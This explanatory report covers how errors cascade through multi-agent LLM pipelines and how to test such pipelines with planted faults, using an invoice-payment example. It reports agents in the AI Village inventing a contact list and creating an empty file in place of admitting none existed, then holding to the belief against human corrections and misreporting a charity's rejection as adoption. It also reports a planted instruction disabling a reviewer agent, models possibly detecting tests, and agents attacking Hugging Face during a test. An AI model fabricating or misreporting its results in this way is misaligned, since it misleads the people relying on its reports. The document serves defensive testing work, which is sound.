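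In a false consensus, collaborating agents agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Reid and colleagues say this typically happens when designers have agents discuss a question and vote. Suppose three checkers vote on whether £42,000 is a plausible price for castings. The first says yes, and the second defers to the first. By the time the third sees two votes in favour, the agreement has become the main reason to believe the answer.

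Agents' shared understanding of a word can also drift without any first error or vote. In the invoice pipeline, "approved" might originally mean that the finance officer approved the invoice. Suppose the checker starts writing "approved" on invoices that match their purchase orders, and the orchestrator starts paying them on that basis. After a few hundred invoices, "approved" means only that the invoice matched its purchase order. Each message was reasonable given how the agents had come to use the word, so an investigator looking for the faulty step might not find one.

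### The misread amount at each stage

The decimal point on invoice 902 is faint. If asked, the reader might well answer that the amount could be £4,200 or £42,000. But the record has a field for the amount and none for doubt, so the checker receives `42000.00` with no sign that the figure is in doubt.

When the checker skips its comparison and reports "passed", the record looks more reliable because two agents now seem to agree on it.

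The orchestrator then adds the amount to a batch of sixty invoices, which comes to £186,400 instead of £148,600. Nobody could spot the mistake from that total without knowing the correct one. The payment agent's principal instructs it to pay a registered supplier a sum within the limit. The reporter then tells the officer that the company paid all sixty invoices and that spending on castings rose sharply this month. The officer is more likely to wonder about the price of castings than to suspect a misplaced decimal point.

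The uncertainty about the page disappears at the first handoff, and later agents that see the word "passed" have no reason to check again. They could find an error only by going back to the invoice or the purchase order.

Misreadings may take especially long to surface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors in the Who&When collection of failed runs. A misread observation typically produced a visible symptom after 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for a fabricated fact, though the figure for misreadings is based on only ten cases. In 90% of 29 long runs from a system with an orchestrator, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but did not use it. The purchase order for invoice 902 is an example of such evidence.

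### A simple model of accumulating errors

The following model is an illustration with invented rates. Let *x(n)* be the share of outputs that are wrong after stage *n*. Each stage turns a correct input into a wrong output with probability *e*, and corrects an inherited error with probability *c*:

*x(n+1) = x(n)(1 − c) + (1 − x(n))e*

The first term is the inherited errors that the stage fails to correct, and the second is the new errors it adds. With a correct original input and *e* = 0.05, the share of wrong outputs grows as follows when *c* is 0.20 or zero.

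| Stages | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 19.9% | 64.2% |

With correction, the rate tends to *e/(e + c)*, or 20%, where each stage corrects as many errors as it adds. Without correction, the rate keeps rising towards 100%.

The long-run rate depends only on the ratio of *e* to *c*, so halving the errors and doubling the corrections both bring it down to 11%. In a short pipeline, halving the errors helps more. After five stages, it leaves 8.0% of outputs wrong, compared with 10.6% for doubling the corrections. A company with five agents would therefore gain somewhat more from improving the reader than from improving the checking by the same factor.

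Real agents differ in *e* and *c*, and they can alter an error instead of keeping or correcting it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured each agent's response separately by running the same task with and without an error and recording how much the agent's input and output changed. To predict how much the final answer would change, they combined these measurements along the path that messages take. Across three Qwen models, their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The method predicts how strongly the system reacts to an error, but not how often it fails. The invoice company would still need to distinguish a small change in wording from an extra zero.

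### The hallucination snowball

The model's weakest assumption is probably that every stage is equally good at correcting errors. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue that errors become harder to catch as agents rework them. They built a pipeline of four agents that report on companies' accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output and tracked them through the pipeline.

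In their account, a false figure passes through four states:

1. **Raw fact.** The researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion.
2. **Derived.** The analyst calculates from this that costs rose by 8.3%.
3. **Narrative.** The writer explains that rising costs reflect disrupted supply chains.
4. **Invisible.** The reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

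For invoice 902, the corresponding states are the amount, the batch total, the reporter's remark about spending and the officer's acceptance of the summary.

Singh and Pawar describe this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances by placing an automatic check at each handoff and counting the false figures it missed.

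| Handoff | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

They advise companies to put the first check at the first handoff and the second at the second handoff, and to leave out the third if money is short. With all three checks, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end.

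The comparison with the end check is not quite fair, because the check could flag a false figure but nothing in the pipeline could then correct it. In a separate experiment, a similar check found 67.1% of the false figures in the final output. An end check would be much more useful than it appears from the survival rates if a company held back flagged reports, and the invoice company can hold back a payment.

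The measured rates also fit the Markov model poorly. Under the model, the share of errors that get past all three checks should be the product of their escape rates, 10.6%. The measured share was 23.1%, barely less than the first check missed alone. All three checks compared figures with reference values in the same way, so errors missed by one were probably missed by the others. This strengthens the case for the early check but makes the formula unreliable for predicting error rates in longer pipelines.

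The advice also depends on where errors begin. Singh and Pawar planted every false figure in the researcher's output, where a check at the first handoff could catch it. In the simple model above, where each stage adds errors and none corrects them, a perfect check after the first stage would only reduce the final error rate from 23% to 19%. So the invoice company should compare the amount with the purchase order as soon as the reader has extracted it, and again just before the bank transfer, because a mistake is hard to reverse once the money is sent.

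Catching an error does not guarantee a correct result either. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the next agents dropped the false figure but did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. A missing amount is much less of a problem in the invoice pipeline, because the payment is only delayed.

### What makes cascades likelier

Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make a pipeline prone to cascading failures: the agents hand off work in free text, they are built on the same model, and nothing checks the result against the original request.

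Free text gives an agent more ways to express a wrong result that looks acceptable. The most detailed evidence on handoffs comes from *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025). In its pipelines, a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. The paper tests eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions, first with simple handoffs and then with a fixed format and validation. The structured version scored higher in 17 of the 24 comparisons and lower in five, by at most 2.3 percentage points. Its largest gain was on programming questions, where the score for three Claude agents rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

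Barrak concludes that structured handoffs prevent errors from compounding, but most of the gain on the programming questions came from the first agent, before any handoff. Claude answered 96.1% of those questions correctly as planner in the structured pipeline, compared with 53.5% when it answered alone in the baseline test, perhaps because the planner's instructions or answer format were better. This is a good reason to write clear instructions, but much weaker evidence that a fixed format stops an error from spreading.

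Barrak's finding that a flawed plan best predicts failure is partly a result of the method, which counts any wrong first answer that later agents fail to fix as the planner's failure. How often they fixed one depended heavily on the questions. On standardised exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers as planner, but only 84 final answers were wrong, so later agents corrected at least 61% of its mistakes. On logic puzzles, they corrected at least 16%, and probably not much more, because they rarely spoiled a correct answer. A company should therefore measure the correction rate on its own invoices instead of relying on one from a study.

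For invoice 902, a fixed format would help most if it required evidence. If the checker has to fill in `{amount_on_invoice, amount_on_order}` instead of writing "passed", it must at least look up the order amount, and ordinary software can compare the two.

Agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so a second agent is less likely to notice the first one's error. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a case in which two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on a route through a street map. Only one could see the walls. It swapped the rows and columns and listed walls that did not exist. The other agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, and the false walls shaped the agreed route. The shared model may have contributed, but a different model might also have accepted the list, because the second agent could not see the walls to check it.

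*From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a model in which an agent is more likely to accept an error the more often it hears it. For example, if each message has a 20% chance of persuading an agent, three independent messages have a 49% chance. In a pipeline, though, all three messages may repeat one misreading. Stronger models do not necessarily resist this better. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with very little correction, while small models stayed more independent. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, and varying the order in which the agents contribute.

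The missing check against the original request is the easiest of the three conditions to fix in the invoice pipeline, because comparing the number with the amounts the officer approved works no matter how many agents handled it or how confident they were.

### How much a central orchestrator helps

An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work ought to correct more errors than agents working separately. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of arranging agents, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with equal computing budgets. They found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limited the amplification to 4.4 times.

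These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures created, based on the text the agents produced. They do not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. The share of tasks that failed, calculated from average success rates, varied far less.

| Arrangement | Error amplification (extra work) | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% |
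| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Orchestrator plus messages between peers | 5.1 | 54.8% |

By these averages, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and agents with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical analysis, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

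The independent agents also never read each other's work, so an error could not spread from one agent to another. An error could still reach the result uncorrected, because the final step joined their outputs without checking them against each other. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of checking than about cascades.

The orchestrator helped more with some errors than others. Failures to mention something already established fell to 8.3% (from a range of 15.8% to 25.2%). Numerical errors fell only to 18.3% (from a range of 20.9% to 24.1%), so an orchestrator may not help much with a misread amount. The task mattered even more. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Processing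 sixty separate invoices is more like the financial task, so an orchestrator is probably a reasonable choice, but the company would still want software to compare the numbers.

### The list of 93 contacts

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents have their own computers, persistent memories and a shared group chat. In mid-2025 four of its agents were trying to organise an event for 100 people. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of reporting that there was no list.

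All four agents then spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. The search took each agent more than eight hours.

Reid and colleagues emphasise the file, which the agents treated as proof that the list was real. A filename containing "Export-93" suggests that somebody exported 93 contacts, and an agent that doesn't open the file has no reason to doubt it. But the belief also spread in other ways. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames "sycophantic agreement" among the agents. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, when the agents believed they had lost sign-ups for the event, an organiser told them that one agent had probably hallucinated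 the sign-ups and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory. Deleting the empty file might therefore not have ended the search.

The case began as a cascade when one agent invented the list and the others accepted it. It became a false consensus when their agreement outweighed human corrections, and it was close to drift once the list was in the records they consulted each day. Real failures can move between these categories, and the remedy changes when they do. Correcting o3 would have been enough on the first day, but later someone would also have had to correct the file and four memories.

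Memory can make a doubtful claim look settled, even when no agent invents anything at the start. Kozobarich observed in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Village agents summarise their memories when these grow too long, and that the summaries keep the conclusions but may drop the doubts attached to them. During a project on poverty, the charity Heifer International politely rejected the agents' benefits checker, but the agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

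### Mixing models as a remedy

The four agents that looked for the contacts in the Village came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them accepted the list. Using models from different companies is a natural remedy if agents on the same model share blind spots, but it did not prevent this error.

This shows that mixing models cannot be relied on to stop a cascade. Mixing may still help, but nobody ran the same event with four copies of one model for comparison. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. The agents also ran on early models, and Tekofsky reports that models from late 2025 invented far fewer resources.

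Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mixing models can lower performance if it brings in weaker ones. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues on web research, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used the strong model throughout. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher than unmixed teams of peers.

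Whether a second model helps depends on what it receives. If the checker receives only `42000.00`, even a model from another company has nothing to check the number against. If it receives the invoice image, it may notice the decimal point that the reader missed, and a different model is then probably worth using. The Village agents had no list to examine, only a file and each other's claims about it. Opening the file and finding it empty would have been better evidence than a fifth model's agreement.

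## Testing a pipeline by planting faults

The invoice company can use fault injection to find out whether its agents accept one another's errors before a real payment goes wrong. This means planting a known error in a system to see how far it spreads and whether anything catches it. Engineers have long tested hardware and computer networks this way, often by cutting a connection or dropping a message. In a pipeline of agents, the more worrying fault is usually a message that arrives on time and looks normal but is wrong.

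### What separate tests miss

Suppose the company tests the reader alone and finds that it misreads the amount on 1% of invoices. It then gives the checker records with wrong amounts, and the checker catches 95% of them. Multiplying the reader's 1% error rate by the checker's 5% miss rate suggests that a wrong amount gets past both agents on one invoice in 2,000. But suppose a third of the misreadings are on repair invoices, whose purchase orders set no price. The checker catches none of those and 95% of the rest, so a wrong amount gets through on about one invoice in 270. Both tests were accurate, but the checker's test records didn't resemble the ones it receives from the reader.

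Checking only the pipeline's final result can also hide errors. In one experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents with a spare route for evidence completed every task despite planted faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent accepted wrong evidence along the way. A company that counted only correct payments would have seen a perfect record and had no warning of what would happen if the spare route failed.

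Tests of single agents are more informative if they measure how each agent responds to an error as well as how often it makes one. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, combines these responses. They tested it on ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions they built to cover ten areas. Seven are topics such as photosynthesis and blockchain, and the other three are existing collections of questions that require facts from several documents. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly it predicted the final answer would change. The correlation with the measured ranking averaged 0.81 across the ten areas, ranging from 0.50 to 0.93. The predicted size of the change was sometimes far off even when the ranking was good.

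About 100 paired measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates. A company could use the results to decide which handoff to test first, but would still have to test the whole pipeline to learn how often a planted error leads to a bad payment.

### The method

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every handoff, including indirect ones through a shared file, an agent's memory or the supplier register.
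2. Choose faults that could plausibly occur at each handoff.
3. Plant one fault at one handoff, after the sender has finished its message and before the receiver reads it.
4. Run the same job with and without the fault, several times each.
5. Record how many later stages the fault corrupts, whether anything detects it, whether the pipeline recovers, and what harm results.
6. Add a check and repeat the same runs.

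Zhou and colleagues used this approach in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents. They intercepted action requests, tool results, and evidence sent to an agent that verifies or decides. In the runs without a fault, messages passed through the same interception software unchanged, so the software could not have caused a difference in the results.

The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, two types of fault took effect only when the agent called a particular tool, so they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The study excluded the trials in which no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Counting those trials as successes would make a pipeline look safer than it is. For example, if a fault occurs in 71 of 100 trials and spreads in 40, it spreads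 in 56% of the trials where it occurs, but counting all 100 trials would put the rate at 40%.

Faults in the data deserve more attention than crashes, because software usually detects a crash. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, includes four data faults that produce no error message: an outdated value, conflicting values from two tools, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. In the invoice pipeline, these could be a supplier's old bank account, an account number that differs between the invoice and the register, a purchase order for another job, and an order search that returns nothing.

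The program described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) automatically plants faults in agents' messages, model calls and tool calls. It records matching logs of the runs with and without the fault, but users still have to compare the logs themselves.

The main measure of spread is the cascade radius, the number of later stages that one planted error corrupts. For invoice 902, the company would plant £42,000 in the reader's record. The radius is 4 if the checker passes the amount, the orchestrator orders the payment, the payment agent makes it and the reporter describes it as correct. If the checker rejects the amount, the radius is 0. The radius doesn't measure harm, because an error planted in the orchestrator's instruction to the payment agent can corrupt at most two later stages but cost the company just as much money.

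Repeating the runs after adding a check matters because a check may work for one fault and do nothing for another. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 72 of them. Inspecting the evidence and fetching it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent rescued only the other 34.

Fetching the evidence again worked only if the second copy was sound. In one arrangement, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the original message, and none of 18 when the fault also affected the replacement. Asking the reader to look at invoice 902 again has the same limit.

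### How far one planted error travels

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) use cascade radius as one of their main measures in *OrchestraBench*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result. They planted one of five faults near the start and varied the length of the chain from three to seven stages. They tested each fault 30 times at each length, for a total of 750 runs. The table gives the average number of later stages that each fault corrupted.

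| Stages in the chain | Stages after the fault | Misleading context, conflicting results or premature action | Ambiguous delegation | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 |

Tool errors did not spread, because Claude did the calculation by hand when the tool failed. Ambiguous delegation, in which the instruction left the intended calculation unclear, spread in only some runs. The other three faults corrupted every later stage.

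The radius grows with the length of the chain, but an error isn't necessarily more likely to spread in a longer chain. Ambiguous delegation corrupted between 63% and 74% of the available stages at every length, with no clear trend. A simple explanation that fits these figures is that Claude worked out the intended calculation in about 30% of runs and corrupted every downstream stage in the rest. If so, no single run would match an average of 1.4 corrupted stages out of 2. Along with the average, a company should therefore report how many runs had no spread and how many had errors that spread to the end.

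The total spread of the other three faults is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. One model ran every stage, and the faults were in its prompts, so no separate agents exchanged messages. Each calculation also depended on the one before, so an uncorrected error had to spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the radius partly results from this design.

They also presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four office roles. Recovery from tool errors fell from 100% to 70%, and recovery from ambiguous delegation rose from 30% to 40%. The other three faults still spread every time. Since wording alone changed recovery this much, a company should test with its own prompts and documents.

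Retrying a step did not help with those three faults, because the fault was still there on the second attempt. Giving the model the correct earlier value and permission to correct anything that looked wrong raised recovery to 67%. Permission alone gave 8% recovery, no better than the ordinary methods. For the invoice pipeline, this suggests that giving the checker the purchase order would work better than telling it to be more careful.

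### Output that is well formed but wrong

A test can miss a fault by measuring the wrong property. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, distinguished between whether an output had the required format and whether the stage had done its job. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had a version with the full evidence and three damaged versions: a summary that had lost details, a file with parts missing, and a file with contradictions. The model GLM-5.2 took each version through a decision, an audit of that decision and an escalation stage for problems, for a total of 720 calls.

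At the decision stage, 51% of outputs had the right format when the evidence was complete. That rose to 85% with the lossy summaries, 58% with missing parts and 79% with contradictions. But the success rate fell from 51% to zero with every kind of damage. A company that monitored only the format would have thought the pipeline was improving.

Detection and recovery need separate scores because the audit stage reported damaged evidence in all 141 of its well-formed outputs for the damaged versions, but none of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs recovered from the damage.

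The zeros may exaggerate the problem, because Rahman counted a stage as successful only if the model's output included a positive judgment of validity. A model that rightly reported inadequate evidence could count as a failure. In the invoice pipeline, holding a doubtful invoice is often the best result, so the company should score "paid correctly", "held for a good reason" and "paid wrongly" separately. Rahman's pipeline was also unreliable to begin with, since about half its outputs were malformed even with complete evidence.

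Missing information was hard to notice in the larger experiment too. Zhou and colleagues had full detection records for 8,335 failed runs, and 20.7% of these gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its content had changed. It was zero when the whole evidence message failed to arrive, because the receiver noticed it had nothing to work with.

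In one of these silent failures, the final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing. This standard is sensible for payments, though it may seem harsh for a quiz question. If the checker approves an invoice without seeing the order amount, the payment can be correct only by luck.

### Chains that reduce errors

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten topics. Each agent received the question and every earlier answer, then wrote its own. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of an answer lacked factual support. The score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains.

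Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted material as well as correcting it. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35%, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. If a test counts only the errors that remain, an agent can improve its score by leaving the amount off an invoice record.

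The order of the models probably explains part of the improvement. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Later answers may have been better partly because a better model wrote them. In a separate comparison of model orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.418 when GPT-5.3 went first. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, but by less than the main result suggests.

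These results concern errors that the agents made themselves. The experiment's design also includes chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but the paper gives no separate results for them, so it doesn't show whether longer chains continue to improve or how they would handle a single serious planted error.

### Faults in plans and instructions

A pipeline can also fail because its plan or its prompts are wrong. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault by altering prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and misdirecting messages. They tested three existing multi-agent systems: MetaGPT, which writes code; Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables; and Camel, which they used for online shopping tasks. They tested each system with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

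*MAS-FIRE* covers more types of fault than *OrchestraBench* and uses real multi-agent systems, but it doesn't count the stages that a fault corrupts. Its overall measure is the share of tasks that a system can still complete:

*Robustness = tasks completed with the fault ÷ tasks completed without it*

Three further rates show where a system's defences fail:

*Response = runs with a protective response ÷ all runs with the fault*

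*Repair = runs in which the response fixed the fault ÷ runs with a response*

*Final success = runs that completed the task ÷ runs with a response*

Suppose the company plants a wrong amount in 60 runs. The pipeline responds in 48, corrects the amount in 40 and pays the invoice properly in 36. The response rate is 80%. Among the 48 runs with a response, the repair rate is 83% and the final success rate is 75%. In at least four runs, the pipeline corrected the amount but something else went wrong. For example, the payment agent may have used the old figure before the correction reached it. Counting the corrupted stages as well would help locate the problem.

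Faulty plans hurt MetaGPT, whose agents work in a fixed sequence, much more than Table-Critic, which reviews and revises its work. Jia and colleagues planted plans that the agents could not carry out, for instance because a step called for a tool that didn't exist. MetaGPT then completed 44% as many tasks as usual with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic completed more than 89% with either model.

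A planted instruction could disable that review. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's reviewing agent to trust another agent unconditionally, and also planted errors in that other agent's reasoning. Table-Critic then completed 71% of its usual tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, which followed the bad instruction more closely. Both models are old by now, but the result is a good reason to put some checks in ordinary software, where an instruction in a prompt cannot disable them.

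Some of the failures in *MAS-FIRE* may be due to luck, because each task ran only once per condition. With GPT-5 and no planted fault, Camel completed just 38% of its tasks. If some of those successes were lucky, Camel would have failed some of the same tasks on a second fault-free run. A tester can measure this by running the fault-free version twice and counting the tasks that succeed the first time but fail the second.

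### A test plan for the invoice pipeline

The company could copy its pipeline into a closed test environment, connect the copy to a dummy bank and test it on 60 past invoices for which staff know the right outcome. It would run each invoice twice without a fault and once with each fault below, for 540 runs in total.

| Planted fault | Where the company plants it | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| £4,200 becomes £42,000, and the order gives a price | Reader's record | The checker rejects the amount |
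| £4,200 becomes £9,200, and the order gives no price | Reader's record | The pipeline holds the invoice for a person |
| A new bank account replaces the registered one | Reader's record | The payment software refuses, and the officer sees both accounts |
| The order amount is missing | Checker's result | The orchestrator asks for it |
| "The officer has approved the new account", with no approval on file | Checker's result | The payment software finds no approval and holds the invoice |
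| The plan omits the officer's list of approved invoices | Orchestrator's plan | Software compares the payments with the list and stops the extra ones |
| A payment instruction arrives twice | Orchestrator's message to the payment agent | The payment agent makes one transfer |

Real invoices vary, so the company would scale the false amounts to fit each one. It would also use orders with and without prices where a fault requires them.

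To plant a **false approval**, the company adds the sentence about the officer and a new account number to the checker's result. If the orchestrator accepts it and orders the payment, but the payment software finds no approval and refuses, the radius is 1 and the company loses nothing. If the payment goes through and the reporter writes that the officer approved the account, the radius is 3. The company should also run a version with a genuine approval on file, because a pipeline that refuses every new account would pass the first test without being useful. In a harder version, the company attaches a genuine approval for invoice 881 to invoice 902.

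*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants a comparable fault by overriding the decision of a guardrail, a control that allows or blocks an agent's action. It also sends tasks to the wrong agent. The company could imitate this by sending an unchecked record straight to the payment agent.

**The fault in the orchestrator's plan.** The correct plan is to pay the invoices on the officer's list once the checker has passed them. The company changes it to "pay every invoice that the checker passes". As with the double payment to Hartley Castings, every subagent can then do its part correctly and the result can still be wrong, so the test has to compare the payments with the officer's request.

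This fault has no effect if every invoice in the batch is on the list, so the company must include some that aren't. The company should also change the plan in the orchestrator's own context. If it changes only the subagents' assignments, the orchestrator still has the correct plan and may notice the mismatch, so the test would be a poor imitation of an orchestrator that has misunderstood the request.

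If unapproved payments get through, the company can add the comparison with the officer's list and then run all seven faults again. The new check might, for instance, stop genuine invoices because a supplier writes its invoice numbers differently.

### What sixty runs can rule out

Suppose the false approval doesn't spread in any of its 60 runs. If the true chance that it spreads is *p*, the chance of seeing no spread in *n* independent runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

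*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 60 runs, this is 4.9%. A perfect result is therefore still compatible with a fault that spreads about one time in twenty.

| Runs with no spread | Highest plausible rate of spread |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the fault spreads once in 60 runs, the upper limit rises to 7.7%. By the same arithmetic, if Claude never recovered from a fault in 30 runs of a published experiment, its true recovery rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

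The runs also have to be independent. Running one invoice 60 times shows how the pipeline handles that invoice, but may reveal little about how it handles handwritten ones. If the 60 invoices come from 20 suppliers and each supplier's invoices look alike, the 60 runs could provide little more evidence than 20 independent runs.

Whether a limit of 5% is good enough depends on how often the fault occurs, which fault injection doesn't measure. Suppose the company processes 720 invoices a year and the reader misreads one in a thousand. Even if 5% of misreadings reached the bank, the company would make a wrong payment only about once in 28 years. But a thief can keep trying, and if each forged invoice has a 5% chance of success, sending 20 different ones gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The company should therefore use most of its runs to test faults that an attacker can cause.

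### Where planted faults mislead

A planted fault may be easier to spot than a real one. An agent could reject £42,000 for a small order because the sum is absurd, but still accept £4,700. Claude Opus 5 accepted Wang and Mannby's forged correction far more often once they had removed the clues that it was fake. The company can base planted faults on its own past mistakes. It can also mix planted records with real ones and ask staff to pick out the planted ones. If staff can do this easily, the agents may be able to as well.

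The basic method plants one fault at a time, but faults also occur together. Yu and colleagues compared an error at a single agent with an error in material that several agents shared. Across three models, the single-agent error lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, and the shared error by 16 to 27 points. In the invoice pipeline, a false entry in the supplier register could mislead the checker, the payment software and the officer at once.

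For the same reason, a backup can look better in a test than it would in use. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested completed 53.0% of tasks despite planted faults when they had a spare route for evidence, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% in the two arrangements without one. But most of that advantage came from faults planted as the evidence was handed on, when the spare route still carried a sound copy. When the fault came earlier, as when a request for work was lost, both routes depended on the same affected information, and the spare one made almost no difference. If the reader had misread the page, both routes would have carried the same wrong amount.

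The number of runs grows quickly when faults are combined. The seven faults in the test plan make 21 pairs, and testing each pair on 60 invoices would take 1,260 more runs. The company could begin with pairs that one event might cause, such as a thief sending a new account number along with a forged approval.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. A supplier called Test Ltd or a bank that never rejects a payment could reveal the test, and the model might then be more careful than usual. Using copies of real documents makes the test harder to recognise. The company can also compare how often the agents question an invoice in the test and in ordinary use. If they do so twice as often in the test, the company should distrust the result. Similar rates would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the model hadn't noticed.

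Finally, a test with live access can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In the invoice pipeline, a planted account number could lead to a real transfer, or stay in an agent's memory and redirect a payment weeks later. The company therefore needs a dummy bank, email that cannot leave the test environment, and separate copies of the register and the agents' memories, which it deletes afterwards. These precautions make the test less like ordinary use, so the agents may recognise it more easily.

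### Simulation and staged release

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute partly addressed these problems in their 2025 report. They advise companies to test in increasingly realistic stages and to increase the system's exposure to possible harm only gradually. They also recommend combining evidence from simulation, analysis of how the system behaves, benchmarks, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

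The invoice pipeline could start in the closed environment with planted faults. In the next stage, the agents could process real invoices and propose payments, while clerks continue to make the payments. The agents would face real combinations of faults and have less reason to suspect a test, but would still have no access to money. The company could then let the pipeline pay registered suppliers up to £500, with the officer confirming each payment, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

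Staged release doesn't remove the problem of rare faults. At 60 invoices a month, a month without a bad payment is still consistent with a true rate of about one bad payment in twenty, and the month may not include any forged invoices. The company would have to keep planting faults during the later stages, with software that stops any planted payment before it reaches the bank. It should also repeat the tests after changing a model, a prompt or a permission. If it moves the reader to a cheaper model, for example, the earlier results no longer show what the checker will receive.
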